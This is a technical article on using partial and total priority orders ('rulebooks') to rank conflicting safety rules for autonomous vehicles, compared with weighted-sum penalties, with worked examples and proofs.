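# Partial orders for ranking safety constraints in autonomous systems, compared with weighted penalties

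## Why safety rules conflict and two ways to rank them

An autonomous vehicle or robot has to meet many requirements at once. A self-driving car must avoid collisions, obey traffic law and reach its destination, preferably while giving its passengers a smooth ride. Sometimes no plan meets all the requirements, so designers have to decide in advance which ones take priority, and there are two main ways to do this. They can rank the requirements, either in a single list or in a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Or they can give each requirement a numerical weight and have the system choose the plan with the lowest total penalty, calculated by multiplying each violation by its weight and adding the results.

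*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a car that is moving too fast to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The car can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or avoid it by illegally crossing a double solid line. Most drivers would cross the line if nothing was coming the other way. Censi and colleagues get the same choice by ranking the rule against collisions above the rule against crossing the line.

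Safety rules can conflict even in ordinary driving. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, found an example in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when they pass a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. To pass a badly parked vehicle on a road with such a line, a car may have to break one of these rules, unless the lane is wide enough for two cars with a metre between them. It could wait behind the vehicle without breaking either rule, but it would make no progress. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, points out that on a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, an autonomous car may raise the risk of an accident whichever speed it picks.

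Designers could write exceptions into the rules, so that the ban on crossing the line would not apply when an obstacle blocks the lane and the other side is clear. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, judge this cumbersome and often intractable, because designers would have to list every combination of requirements that might conflict. Fifteen rules have more than 32,000 subsets. So the vehicle usually has to resolve conflicts while it plans, and it needs a general way to decide which rules matter more.

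### Hard constraints, soft constraints and degrees of violation

Engineers often start by sorting constraints into two broad classes, hard and soft. No plan may break a hard constraint. A plan may break a soft one, but the planner then adds a penalty to whatever else it is minimising, such as travel time.

Making every safety rule a hard constraint can leave the planner with no plan, because each hard constraint removes the plans that break it. In front of the obstacle, the collision rule removes every plan that stays in the lane and the line rule removes every plan that leaves it, so the problem is infeasible. In one driving scenario in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the solver found no feasible trajectory while it enforced every rule. When it could relax the minimum-speed rule, which had the lowest priority, it found a trajectory that broke only that rule, with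 a violation score of 0.646.

Making every constraint soft removes the infeasibility, but a soft constraint does not guarantee that its limit will be respected. In *Model Predictive Control of a Granulation System Using Soft Output Constraints*, Gatzke and Doyle simulated a plant that turns powder into granules and put soft constraints on the particle sizes. When they set these constraints exactly at the real limits, the sizes still went past them. To reduce the breaches, they had to set the constraints much tighter than the real limits.

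Process engineers therefore divide hard constraints into two kinds. Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001), in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, separate those that can never be relaxed, such as physical limits, from those that the controller relaxes only when the whole set is inconsistent. Most traffic rules are of the second kind, since a car should break them only when it must. When several rules can be relaxed, the controller needs an order in which to relax them. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, observe that the division into hard and soft constraints is already a priority order with two levels. Their example of a self-driving car needs three: avoid collisions, then stay on the road, then keep to the speed limit.

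If a car may break a rule, it also matters by how much. A 45 km/h speed limit could give a score of 0 to a car that always stays below it and 1 to a car that ever goes above it. But a car that has to exceed the limit for one second to get clear of a hazard then scores 1 even if it slows down again, so the score gives it no incentive to do so. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure the time the car spends above the limit, or to multiply that time by the difference between its highest speed and the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still improves the score when the car can no longer avoid an impact.

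Such a function, called a violation metric, gives each trajectory a number that is zero when the trajectory meets the requirement and grows with the breach. A trajectory here means one possible course of events, including the motion of the vehicle and everything around it. A rule is a requirement together with its violation metric, so travel time and comfort can be rules too. The laws of physics limit what the car can do, but breaking a rule does not exclude a trajectory, so the car takes the least bad outcome when every available one is bad.

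### Partial orders and total orders

Rule violations are measured in different units, such as joules, seconds and metres, and the units don't determine how many seconds over a line are as bad as one joule of impact. A priority order ranks the rules by importance without needing that conversion.

The most general kind of order in use here is a preorder: a relation, read as "has at least the priority of", with two properties. It is reflexive, meaning that every rule has at least its own priority. And it is transitive: if rule *a* has at least the priority of *b*, and *b* at least that of *c*, then *a* has at least the priority of *c*. Two different rules can then stand to each other in three ways:

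- The relation holds from *a* to *b* but not back, and *a* outranks *b*.
- The relation holds in both directions, and the two rules are equal in rank.
- The relation holds in neither direction, and the two rules are incomparable.

A partial order is a preorder in which no two rules are equal in rank. A total order is a partial order in which every two rules can be compared, so the rules form a single ranking from highest to lowest. Censi and colleagues introduced the term "rulebook" for a finite set of rules with a preorder that defines their priorities.

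A partial order can be drawn as a diagram with "people" at the top, "property" and "animals" side by side beneath it, and "comfort" at the bottom. Lines run from people down to property and to animals, and from each of those down to comfort. A rule outranks every rule below it that the lines lead to, so protecting people outranks comfort even though no single line joins them. No downward path connects property and animals, so they are incomparable, which is how Wongpiromsarn treats them. In a total order, the designer would have to put one above the other.

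Two rules have equal rank when someone has judged that they belong on the same level, and they are incomparable when nobody has judged how they rank against each other. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, has an example of equal rank in the clearance a car keeps on its left and on its right. Because the relation is transitive, any rule that outranks left clearance must also outrank right clearance. This need not hold for incomparable rules. If the rules about property and animals are incomparable, a designer could add a rule about cargo that ranks below the property rule and is unranked against the animal rule.

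Different vehicles can use different orders. *ScenicRules* allows for an ambulance on duty that ranks progress above the rules of the road and may temporarily drive against traffic.

### Three ways to compare trajectories

Ranking the rules does not by itself determine a trajectory. Suppose the car facing the obstacle has four options, with made-up but plausible numbers. It can brake in its lane and hit the obstacle with 20 kilojoules of energy. It can swerve fully and spend 3 seconds over the line. It can swerve partly, with a glancing contact of 2 kilojoules and 1 second over the line. Or it can swerve fully and return slowly, spending 5 seconds over the line. The last three columns give weighted totals, counting each kilojoule as 1 and each second over the line as 0.2, 5 or 20.

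| Trajectory | Impact (kJ) | Over the line (s) | Total at 0.2 | Total at 5 | Total at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Swerve fully | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 15 | 60 |
| Swerve partly | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 7 | 22 |
| Swerve, return late | 0 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 100 |

Pareto dominance needs neither priorities nor weights. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines one trajectory as dominating another if it is no worse on any count and strictly better on at least one. The full swerve dominates the swerve with the late return. Pareto dominance cannot choose between the other three options, because any option that does better than another on one rule does worse on the other rule.

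Lexicographic minimisation uses a total order and works the way a dictionary sorts words. The planner finds the lowest violation it can achieve on the top rule, discards every trajectory that does not achieve it, then minimises violation of the second rule among those left, and so on. If the collision rule ranks first, the lowest achievable impact is zero. That leaves the two full swerves, and the planner uses the second rule to pick the one that takes 3 seconds. If the line rule ranks first, the car brakes in its lane and hits the obstacle. Designers often group several rules into a tier, which counts as a single priority level, and minimise tier by tier.

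No gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one, however small the loss. Vada and colleagues give the example of two lists of violations, (0.10, 0.01, 10,000) and (0.10, 0.011, 0). The first list ranks above the second because its second violation is smaller by 0.001, even though its third is larger by 10,000. Halder and colleagues give a milder example with five trajectories around a broken-down vehicle. The trajectory that makes the most progress ranks below one that makes slightly less but returns to its lane.

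A weighted sum scores each trajectory *x* as *w*₁*r*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ(*x*), where *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the trajectory's violation of rule *i* and *w*ᵢ is a fixed positive number. The weights set an exchange rate between violations, which here is the number of kilojoules of collision energy that count as much as one second over the line. At 0.2 kilojoules per second, the weighted sum puts all four trajectories in the same order as the lexicographic method that ranks collisions first. At any rate between 1 and 18, the partial swerve has the lowest sum, so the car clips the obstacle to spend two fewer seconds over the line. Above 18, the car brakes in its lane and hits the obstacle with 20 kilojoules of energy.

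A rate that works in one scenario can fail in another. If the obstacle is instead a row of parked lorries, so that every crossing takes ten times as long, and the rate stays at 0.2, the total penalty is 6 for the full swerve and 4 for the partial swerve. The car that behaved well before now scrapes a lorry, while the lexicographic choice stays the same. Halder and colleagues object that weights depend heavily on the scenario, that people misread them, and that they often need normalising before anyone can tune them. They also report that weighting is still the most common way to set priorities. It is attractive because a weighted sum turns the whole problem into one number that an ordinary optimiser can minimise, and because under some conditions suitable weights reproduce a priority order. A designer may also want trade-offs that a strict order forbids, such as letting a car scratch a traffic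 cone to avoid spending an hour on the wrong side of the road.

A rulebook can combine these comparisons because a trajectory may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a higher-ranked one. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues suggest ranking collision avoidance above regulatory compliance while leaving energy use and travel time incomparable. A total order makes the comparison lexicographic. If two rules are incomparable and no higher rule decides between the trajectories, the comparison uses Pareto dominance, which may leave several trajectories to choose from. Both Wongpiromsarn and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describe weighted schemes as the case in which all rules have equal rank. Under the definition of Censi and colleagues, however, equal rank alone gives only Pareto dominance, so a weighted scheme also requires the designer to choose weights when merging the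 rules into one score.

### From goal programming to rulebooks

Both methods are older than self-driving cars and go back to goal programming, an operations research technique in which a planner sets a target for each objective and minimises the deviations from it. The MCDM Society's *Short MCDM History* traces the essence of the technique to a 1955 article by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson, and its name to a 1961 book. In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) set out two ways to combine the deviations. A planner can give them relative weights, or "preemptive weights", which are so far apart that multiplying a lower one by any real number, however large, never makes it as large as a higher one. Charnes and Cooper also combined the two, using relative weights within each category and preemptive weights between categories, as many tiered schemes for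 vehicles still do.

The problem arose in chemical plants that use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans over a short horizon, carries out the first step and plans again. A disturbance can make it impossible for any plan to satisfy all the constraints. Vada and colleagues report that several commercial controllers responded by dropping the lowest-priority constraints. Their own method relaxes constraints by the smallest amounts the priorities allow. Gatzke and Doyle, who credit their prioritised scheme to Tyler and Morari, describe the typical order for a chemical process as safety first, then long-term equipment damage, then economics.

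The idea entered robotics through formal logic. Planners could already search for a motion that satisfied a logical specification, but they reported failure if none existed. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues looked for the least-violating plan instead. They used a weighted scheme that gave each specification a reward and maximised the sum. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues sorted safety rules into tiers, measured each breach by how long it lasted, and compared plans lexicographically by tier.

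Emilio Frazzoli worked on both of these papers and on the 2019 rulebook paper, which came from the self-driving company nuTonomy. The main change in the 2019 paper was to drop the requirement for a total order. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ordered groups. They put human safety at the top but considered the other priorities among the groups open to discussion, and they did not think engineers should settle the ones that concern safety and liability. A partial order lets a regulator fix a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, presents rulebooks as a principled way to choose the "lesser evil".

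Whether a priority order is worth the effort depends mainly on what each method guarantees for the important rules when less important ones are violated. It also depends on which preferences a priority order can express that weights cannot, and whether a planner can compute the answer fast enough for a moving car.

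## How a partial order over rules ranks a vehicle's options

A planner has to use a rulebook's ranking of rules to choose between trajectories. If the rules are ranked in a single list, the planner can compare two trajectories rule by rule from the top. A partial order can leave some pairs of rules unranked, so the planner needs a method of comparison that also handles those pairs.

### From ranked rules to ranked trajectories

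Censi and colleagues use the preorder on the rules to define a ranking of trajectories, in which *r*(*x*) is trajectory *x*'s violation of rule *r*:

*Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ that outranks r has r′(x) < r′(y).*

A trajectory *x* is at least as good as a trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, *x* breaks some more important rule less. If *y* is not also at least as good as *x*, then *x* is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable. A trajectory is undominated when no available trajectory is strictly better, and this is what "optimal" means in papers on rulebooks.

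The condition must hold for every rule on which *x* does worse, so a single uncompensated loss is enough to break it. It does not apply to rules on which *x* does better or ties, so *x* is at least as good if it does no worse on any rule.

Only a gain on a rule that outranks *r* can make up for a loss on *r*. Gains on rules that are equal in rank to *r* or incomparable with it don't count. If *x* does worse than *y* on a rule that no other rule outranks, *x* therefore can't be at least as good as *y*. As in lexicographic minimisation, the size of the gain doesn't matter, and one gain can make up for any number of losses on rules ranked below it.

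Listing the priorities between individual rules becomes laborious as their number grows, so *ScenicRules* uses a rulebook with two levels. Designers first rank groups of rules, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. Within each group, which is itself a small rulebook, they might give all the rules equal rank or put those that protect pedestrians and cyclists first.

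### Why the ranking has no cycles

A ranking is only useful for choosing if it is transitive. If trajectory A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, then whichever one the vehicle chose, another would be better. Censi and colleagues prove that the ranking from a rulebook is always transitive. Their proof moves from one rule to a higher one until no higher rule is left. The proof below uses the same idea but starts at the top of the order.

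Suppose *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*. To prove that *x* is at least as good as *z*, we must show that for every rule *r* that *x* breaks more than *z* does, there is a rule that outranks *r* and that *x* breaks less than *z* does.

1. Take *r* and all the rules that outrank it, and keep only those on which the three trajectories don't all have the same score. This collection contains at least *r* itself.
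2. Because the rulebook is finite, the collection contains some rule *s* that no other rule in the collection outranks. On every rule that outranks *s*, the three trajectories tie.
3. With ties everywhere above *s*, nothing could make up for a loss on *s*. So *x* does no worse than *y* on *s*, and *y* does no worse than *z*.
4. The three scores on *s* are not all equal, so *x* must do strictly better than *z* on *s*.
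5. Since *x* does worse than *z* on *r*, the rule *s* cannot be *r*. It therefore outranks *r*, which completes the proof.

Step 2 of the proof uses the assumption that there are finitely many rules, and the result can fail without it. Suppose there are infinitely many rules, each of which outranks the one before. On every odd-numbered rule, *x*, *y* and *z* score 1, 0 and 1. On every even-numbered rule, they score 1, 2 and 0. Whenever *x* does worse than *y* on a rule, it does better on the next, higher-ranked rule, so *x* is at least as good as *y*. Likewise, *y* is at least as good as *z*. But *x* does worse than *z* on every even-numbered rule and never does better, so *z* is strictly better than *x*.

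A similar argument shows that two trajectories are equivalent, meaning that each is at least as good as the other, only if they have the same score on every rule. If they differed anywhere, then because the number of rules is finite, there would be a rule on which they differ but above which they tie on every higher-priority rule. The trajectory with the worse score on that rule would have nothing to make up for it, so it could not be at least as good as the other. When scores are continuous quantities such as energy or time, exact ties on every rule are rare, so two trajectories that the rulebook leaves unranked are usually incomparable rather than tied.

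### Four ways to deal with an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories, each scored on four rules. The blockage rule scores 1 if the obstacle blocks the trajectory, the lane-keeping rule scores 1 if the trajectory crosses the lane boundary, and the clearance rule scores 1 if the car comes too close to the obstacle. The path-length rule's score is the length of the trajectory.

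| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stays in lane and gets stuck | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| *b*: stays in lane and squeezes past | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| *c*: crosses the boundary to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| *d*: crosses the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage outranks lane keeping and clearance, and both of these outrank path length. Lane keeping and clearance are incomparable. Four trajectories make six pairs:

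- ***b* and *a*.** *b* does worse only on path length, and its gain on blockage makes up for that. *a* does worse on blockage, which no rule outranks. So *b* is strictly better.
- ***c* and *a*.** *c* does worse on lane keeping and path length, and its gain on blockage makes up for both. Nothing makes up for *a*'s loss on blockage, so *c* is strictly better.
- ***d* and *a*.** The scores on the top three rules are the same as for *c*, and *d* is strictly better for the same reasons.
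- ***c* and *d*.** They tie on everything except path length, where *c* does better. So *c* is strictly better.
- ***b* and *c*.** *b* does worse on clearance. Only blockage outranks clearance, and the two tie on blockage, so *b* is not at least as good as *c*. But *c* does worse on lane keeping, and again only blockage could make up for it. So *c* is not at least as good as *b*, and the two are incomparable.
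- ***b* and *d*.** The same reasoning applies, and they are incomparable.

This leaves *b* and *c* undominated. The car may squeeze past in its lane or cross the boundary by the shorter path, but it should not get stuck.

Option *b* is incomparable to both *c* and *d*, which doesn't mean it is equally good as either. If it did, *c* and *d* would be as good as each other, but *c* is strictly better than *d*.

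A lower-priority rule cannot make up for a loss on a higher one. Path length decides between *c* and *d* because they tie on every higher rule. It cannot decide between *b* and *c*, even though *b* is shorter, because *b* does worse on clearance, which ranks above path length. The same limit applies in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), where each of several interacting vehicles has its own partially ordered preferences. Metrics that designers add below an existing set only decide between actions that are equal on every metric in that set.

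### Ranking collisions by fault

Priorities can also lead a car to choose the more violent of two crashes. Censi and colleagues tested such a case with the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. They gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both approaching at 1 m/s. One was in the car's own lane, driving against traffic, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

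The violation score was the car's expected speed at impact. With a single rule for all collisions, the planner swerved to avoid a vehicle driving the wrong way in its lane and hit a vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave the car more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and ranked the rule against collisions that would be the car's own fault above the rule against collisions that a third party causes. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

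Under this definition, staying in the lane is strictly better than swerving. Staying scores worse on third-party collisions, but it scores zero on at-fault collisions while swerving does not, and the at-fault rule outranks the third-party rule. Censi and colleagues believe this kind of priority fully captures the idea behind responsibility-sensitive safety, a 2017 model that defines each road user's responsibilities when there is a risk of collision.

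The two impact speeds do not affect the decision. With only these two rules, the car would still stay in its lane if the at-fault collision were a light scrape and the other were likely to kill someone. A designer who finds that unacceptable could add a rule about injuries to people and rank it above both fault rules. The planner would then compare fault only between options with the same expected injuries.

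### Total orders and equal ranks

The two fault rules form a total order, and with a total order the general definition reduces to lexicographic ranking. If trajectory *x* does better than *y* on the highest-priority rule where their scores differ, every rule on which *x* does worse has lower priority, so this one gain makes up for all of those losses. Nothing makes up for *y*'s loss, because the two trajectories tie on every higher-priority rule, so *x* is strictly better whatever the remaining scores are.

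Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021), in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, work through a total order of three rules. In order of priority, the car should keep a minimum clearance from other objects, stay in its lane, and reach its goal in zero time. No car can meet the last requirement, but a quicker trajectory scores better than a slower one. In the example, a parked car stands in the lane and the law forbids crossing the lane boundary. The moving car can stop behind the parked one, drive straight past too close to it, or steer around it with enough clearance.

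If the lane is wide, steering around is best. Stopping comes next because it also satisfies the top two rules but never reaches the goal, and driving straight past comes last. If the lane is narrow, steering around means crossing the boundary, so stopping becomes the best option and the car waits indefinitely. An advantage of ranking rules stated in general terms is that nobody had to write a separate instruction for narrow lanes. But the result may not be what the designers wanted. The car gives up progress first because that rule is at the bottom here, whereas in the example from Censi and colleagues the blockage rule was at the top, which made getting stuck the worst outcome.

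Collin and colleagues suggest that designers who dislike this result change either the priorities or the way they measure violations. For instance, designers could make the minimum clearance depend on the car's speed, so that the car could pass the parked car slowly without breaking the clearance rule.

If all the rules have equal rank, a gain on one rule can't make up for a loss on another, so the comparison reduces to Pareto dominance. The same happens if all the rules are incomparable. The definition depends only on which rules outrank which, so replacing "equal" with "incomparable" leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged as long as the strict priorities stay the same. The distinction matters when designers edit the rulebook, because they are allowed to merge rules of equal rank into a single score.

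### Justifying the choice of a trajectory

After a crash or a complaint, someone may point out that another trajectory would have done better on some rule *r*. Wongpiromsarn proves that if the chosen trajectory is undominated, it does better than the alternative on some other rule that outranks *r*, has equal rank or is incomparable with it.

If the undominated trajectory did better only on rules below *r*, the alternative's gain on *r* would make up for all its losses on those rules. The alternative would then be strictly better, which contradicts the assumption that no trajectory is. Wongpiromsarn states the result for planning under uncertainty, where each score measures how far a risk exceeds an accepted threshold. In that setting, the undominated trajectory must also break the other rule less in some set of circumstances that has a probability above zero.

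Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a car travelling at 15 m/s that detects a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Slowing down gently scores 1.77 on the rule about helping the flow of traffic, which is worse than the 0 for keeping its speed. But if a pedestrian steps into the road whatever the car does, slowing down reduces the square of the impact speed from 225 to 175. Avoiding harm to pedestrians outranks traffic flow, so slowing down is justified under some of the risk settings Wongpiromsarn considers.

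A dominated trajectory can sometimes support such a reply too, so the reply does not prove that the trajectory was undominated. Suppose a rulebook has two incomparable rules at the top, one about damage to property and one about injury to animals. A rule about shifting the cargo ranks below only the property rule, and a rule about frightening livestock ranks below only the animal rule. A car damages more property and injures more animals than it would have on an alternative trajectory, but it shifts its cargo less and frightens less livestock. If someone complains about the property, the manufacturer can reply that the car frightened less livestock, since the livestock rule does not rank below the property rule. If someone complains about the injured animals, it can reply that the cargo shifted less. The alternative was still strictly better, because its gain on property outweighs the extra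 cargo shifting and its gain on animal injuries outweighs the extra frightened livestock.

The definition sets a stricter condition for a conclusive defence against a given alternative. The manufacturer must name a rule on which the chosen trajectory does better, and show that the alternative does not do better on any rule that outranks that one. In the obstacle example, *b* has this defence against *c* because it does better on lane keeping and ties with *c* on blockage, the only rule that outranks lane keeping. Trajectory *d* has no defence against *c* because it does not do better on any rule.

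Investigators can only check such a defence if they can calculate the scores themselves. Collin and colleagues therefore recommend that outside observers should be able to measure every rule from what happened, without knowing what the car's sensors could see. They also point out that developers can test a rulebook before any car uses it, by checking how it ranks sample trajectories. This helps developers distinguish a planner that fails to find a good trajectory from a rulebook that ranks a bad trajectory too highly.

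Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* reports on a 2026 journal paper by Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*. In the article, Wongpiromsarn argues that combining all the goals into one number makes it hard to see why a robot acted as it did. Identifying every optimal action under a set of priorities would let engineers, regulators and courts check whether the robot kept to those priorities. People would still have to argue separately about whether the priorities were right.

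### What incomparable rules leave open

One objection to partial orders is that they leave some behaviour unspecified. In the obstacle example, the rulebook does not determine whether the car crosses the lane boundary, so two manufacturers could follow the same rulebook and build cars that behave differently. Censi and colleagues show this in another test, in which the research car had to pass a stationary vehicle, by comparing two orders that are both consistent with the original rulebook. When they ranked lane keeping above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane but passed closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed. When they ranked clearance higher, the path crossed the boundary and left enough room.

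Censi and colleagues reply that this freedom is intended. They follow the maxim that "good specifications specify little" and want to leave engineers free to decide details that do not matter to whoever writes the rulebook. In the Iowa State University article, Slutsky gives the example of a law that could put avoiding harm to people and property at the top without ranking staying in the lane against staying away from the kerb. Each manufacturer could then rank those two goals as it liked, provided both stayed below avoiding harm.

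The freedom also has limits, because no manufacturer that follows the rulebook may let its car get stuck behind the obstacle or take the longer path around it. A regulator can still test whether a car does either. In the process that Censi and colleagues describe, developers add priorities to the incomplete set until they have a total order, which the car's planner uses. Collin and colleagues likewise expect that developers might require a total order, which should agree with the more general rulebook.

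The reply is convincing for lanes and kerbs, where most people would accept either choice. It is less convincing for property and animals, because regulators might leave that pair unranked when they disagree about it or have not yet considered it. The definition treats both cases the same as indifference, and in all three the manufacturer decides.

Manufacturers can create a cycle if they settle incomparable pairs of trajectories one at a time. Suppose a manufacturer chooses *b* over *c* in one review and *d* over *b* in another. Each choice is allowed by itself, but *c* is strictly better than *d*, so *b* ranks above *c*, *c* above *d*, and *d* above *b*. Ranking the two rules instead of the individual trajectories avoids such cycles, because every rulebook gives a transitive ranking.

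## Completing, extending and learning the priority order

A regulator may rank only a few rules, but a planner has to return a single trajectory. Someone therefore has to add priorities and rules to the original rulebook, preferably without overturning the decisions already in it. Censi and colleagues define three changes that meet this condition:

- adding a priority between two incomparable rules
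- merging two rules of equal rank into one, with a function that strictly increases in both scores, such as a weighted sum with positive weights
- adding a new rule below all the others

Each change provably produces a refinement of the original rulebook. If trajectory *x* was strictly better than trajectory *y* before the change, it is still strictly better afterwards.

Adding a priority only creates more ways to make up for a loss, so *x* stays at least as good as *y*. The two also can't become equivalent, because their scores differ on at least one rule.

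Merging two rules of equal rank is safe because they have the same rules above them. If *x* has a worse merged score than *y*, it did worse on at least one of the two original rules, and a gain on a higher rule made up for that loss. The same gain makes up for the worse merged score. Merging can also hide a gain that *x* made on one of the two rules, but only if *x* did worse on the other. The gain on the higher rule that made up for that loss can then replace the hidden gain.

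Adding a rule at the bottom of the order doesn't change how *x* and *y* are ranked, because *x* already does better than *y* on some older rule that outranks the new one. The new rule can only break ties between trajectories that score the same on every older rule.

The proof for merging fails if the function is not strictly increasing. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts rules into classes of equal rank, puts the classes in a total order, and compares trajectories by the largest score in the highest class they violate. Suppose one trajectory scores 5 and 0 on two rules of equal rank, and another scores 5 and 3. The first is better under the original definition, but the largest score is 5 for both. A planner that compares only the largest scores would then compare the two on a lower class, and might choose the second.

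### Adding a rule higher up

The theorem covers a new rule only if it goes at the bottom of the priority order. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist, and its rulebook has two rules, with lane keeping ranked above travel time. The designers decide to add a third rule about leaving enough room for cyclists.

| Trajectory | Over the line (s) | Travel time (s) | Clearance shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
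| Pass in lane | 0 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Pass over the line | 2 | 41 | 0 |
| Wait behind | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The position of the new rule determines the ranking:

| Position of the clearance rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| No such rule | Pass in lane, wait behind, pass over the line |
| Below both rules | Pass in lane, wait behind, pass over the line |
| Between the two rules | Wait behind, pass in lane, pass over the line |
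| Above both rules | Wait behind, pass over the line, pass in lane |

Putting the new rule at the top makes the previously best trajectory the worst. Putting it in the middle reverses only the preference between passing in lane and waiting, which tie on lane keeping.

The designers could also rank clearance, like lane keeping, above travel time and leave clearance and lane keeping unranked relative to each other. Passing in lane and passing over the line then become incomparable, so the old preference between them disappears. If the designers later give the two rules equal rank and merge them, either way of passing can be preferred. Passing over the line is preferred if a metre of missing clearance counts for more than four seconds spent over the line.

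This is awkward in practice, because a newly discovered safety problem usually calls for a rule near the top. Developers who add one have to retest every choice the old rulebook settled. They can avoid some of this work by writing the rulebook from the top down, with safety first and comfort last. Censi and colleagues prove that developers can add several new rules at once, ranked among themselves in any way, as long as every new rule is below every old one.

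### What a developer decides by completing the order

Developers who keep adding priorities end up with a total order, called a completion of the original partial order. In the earlier example of a car facing an obstacle, only lane keeping and clearance were incomparable, so there are two completions. If lane keeping ranks higher, squeezing past in the lane comes first, followed by the short path over the boundary, the long path over it, and getting stuck. If clearance ranks higher, the two paths over the boundary come first and squeezing past drops to third. The research car's two paths around a stationary vehicle followed the same pattern.

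The best trajectory under a completion is always undominated under the original rulebook. If some available trajectory were strictly better under the original, it would also be strictly better under the completion, by the theorem, so the chosen one would not be the best. A regulator can therefore hold a manufacturer to the original rulebook without knowing how the manufacturer completed it.

Some undominated trajectories, however, are not the best under any completion. Suppose a car can pass a parked van in three ways. It can stay in its lane and pass 60 cm too close, spend 4 seconds over the line with full clearance, or move out slightly, passing 5 cm too close and spending 1 second over the line. All three are undominated if clearance and lane keeping are incomparable. Under a total order, the best option is the first or the second, depending on which rule ranks higher, and never the third,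 which many drivers would choose.

A developer who wants the compromise can give the two rules equal rank and merge them. If one second over the line counts as much as 10 cm of missing clearance, the totals are 60, 40 and 15, and the compromise wins. This sets an exchange rate, as any weighted scheme does, but only between these two rules, so no choice of rate can make the car accept a worse result on a higher-priority rule.

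Censi and colleagues tested a merged rule on a car that had to turn left at an intersection while a stationary vehicle blocked its move into the left lane. The merged score was the penalty for changing lanes too close to the intersection plus a constant times the penalty for turning away from the lane's normal path. The car's planned path was different with a positive constant than with a constant of zero. The theorem does not cover a constant of zero, because the merged score then ignores turning.

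### When a partial order has only one consistent completion

Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that a rulebook with incomparable rules does not give a car well-defined behaviour. They wanted each car to commit to one priority order as long as other road users behave as it assumes, for instance by putting safety first. This commitment would also help assign blame after an accident. To make it precise, they asked which partial orders can be turned into a full ranking without arbitrary choices.

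In their framework, a car either meets a requirement or fails it, with no degrees of violation. A "consistent evaluator" gives a value to every set of requirements that a car might meet, and these values form a single ranking, possibly with ties. It must satisfy five conditions:

1. Meeting any requirement is better than meeting none.
2. If each of two sets contains a requirement of the same value, removing both leaves the comparison between the sets unchanged.
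3. If no requirement in one set has the same value as a requirement in the other, the set with the most valuable single requirement is better.
4. A requirement with higher priority has a higher value.
5. Two unranked requirements may differ in value only if the order supports the difference indirectly. The less valuable one must rank below something as valuable as the other, and the more valuable one must rank above something as valuable as the first.

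Phan-Minh and colleagues prove that a finite partial order has a consistent evaluator exactly when its requirements can be sorted into levels that respect the priorities and meet three further conditions. First, no two requirements on the same level are ranked against each other. Second, every requirement outside a level is ranked against at least one requirement on it. Third, every requirement belongs to a chain that has one member on every level, with each member outranking the next.

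An order that puts people above property and animals, and leaves those two unranked against each other, passes this test with two levels. It fails if designers add cargo below property and leave cargo unranked against animals. Cargo needs a third level, but no chain of three includes animals. If animals share a level with property, they are worth more than cargo, although the order ranks them above nothing on cargo's level. If they share a level with cargo, they are worth less than property, although the order ranks nothing on property's level above them. Both placements violate condition 5. Ranking animals above cargo solves the problem.

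Adding a single priority can also remove the evaluator. Three unranked requirements have an evaluator, but they lose it if a designer ranks the first above the second and leaves the third unranked. Adding a new requirement below all the others never removes the evaluator, because it makes every chain one step longer.

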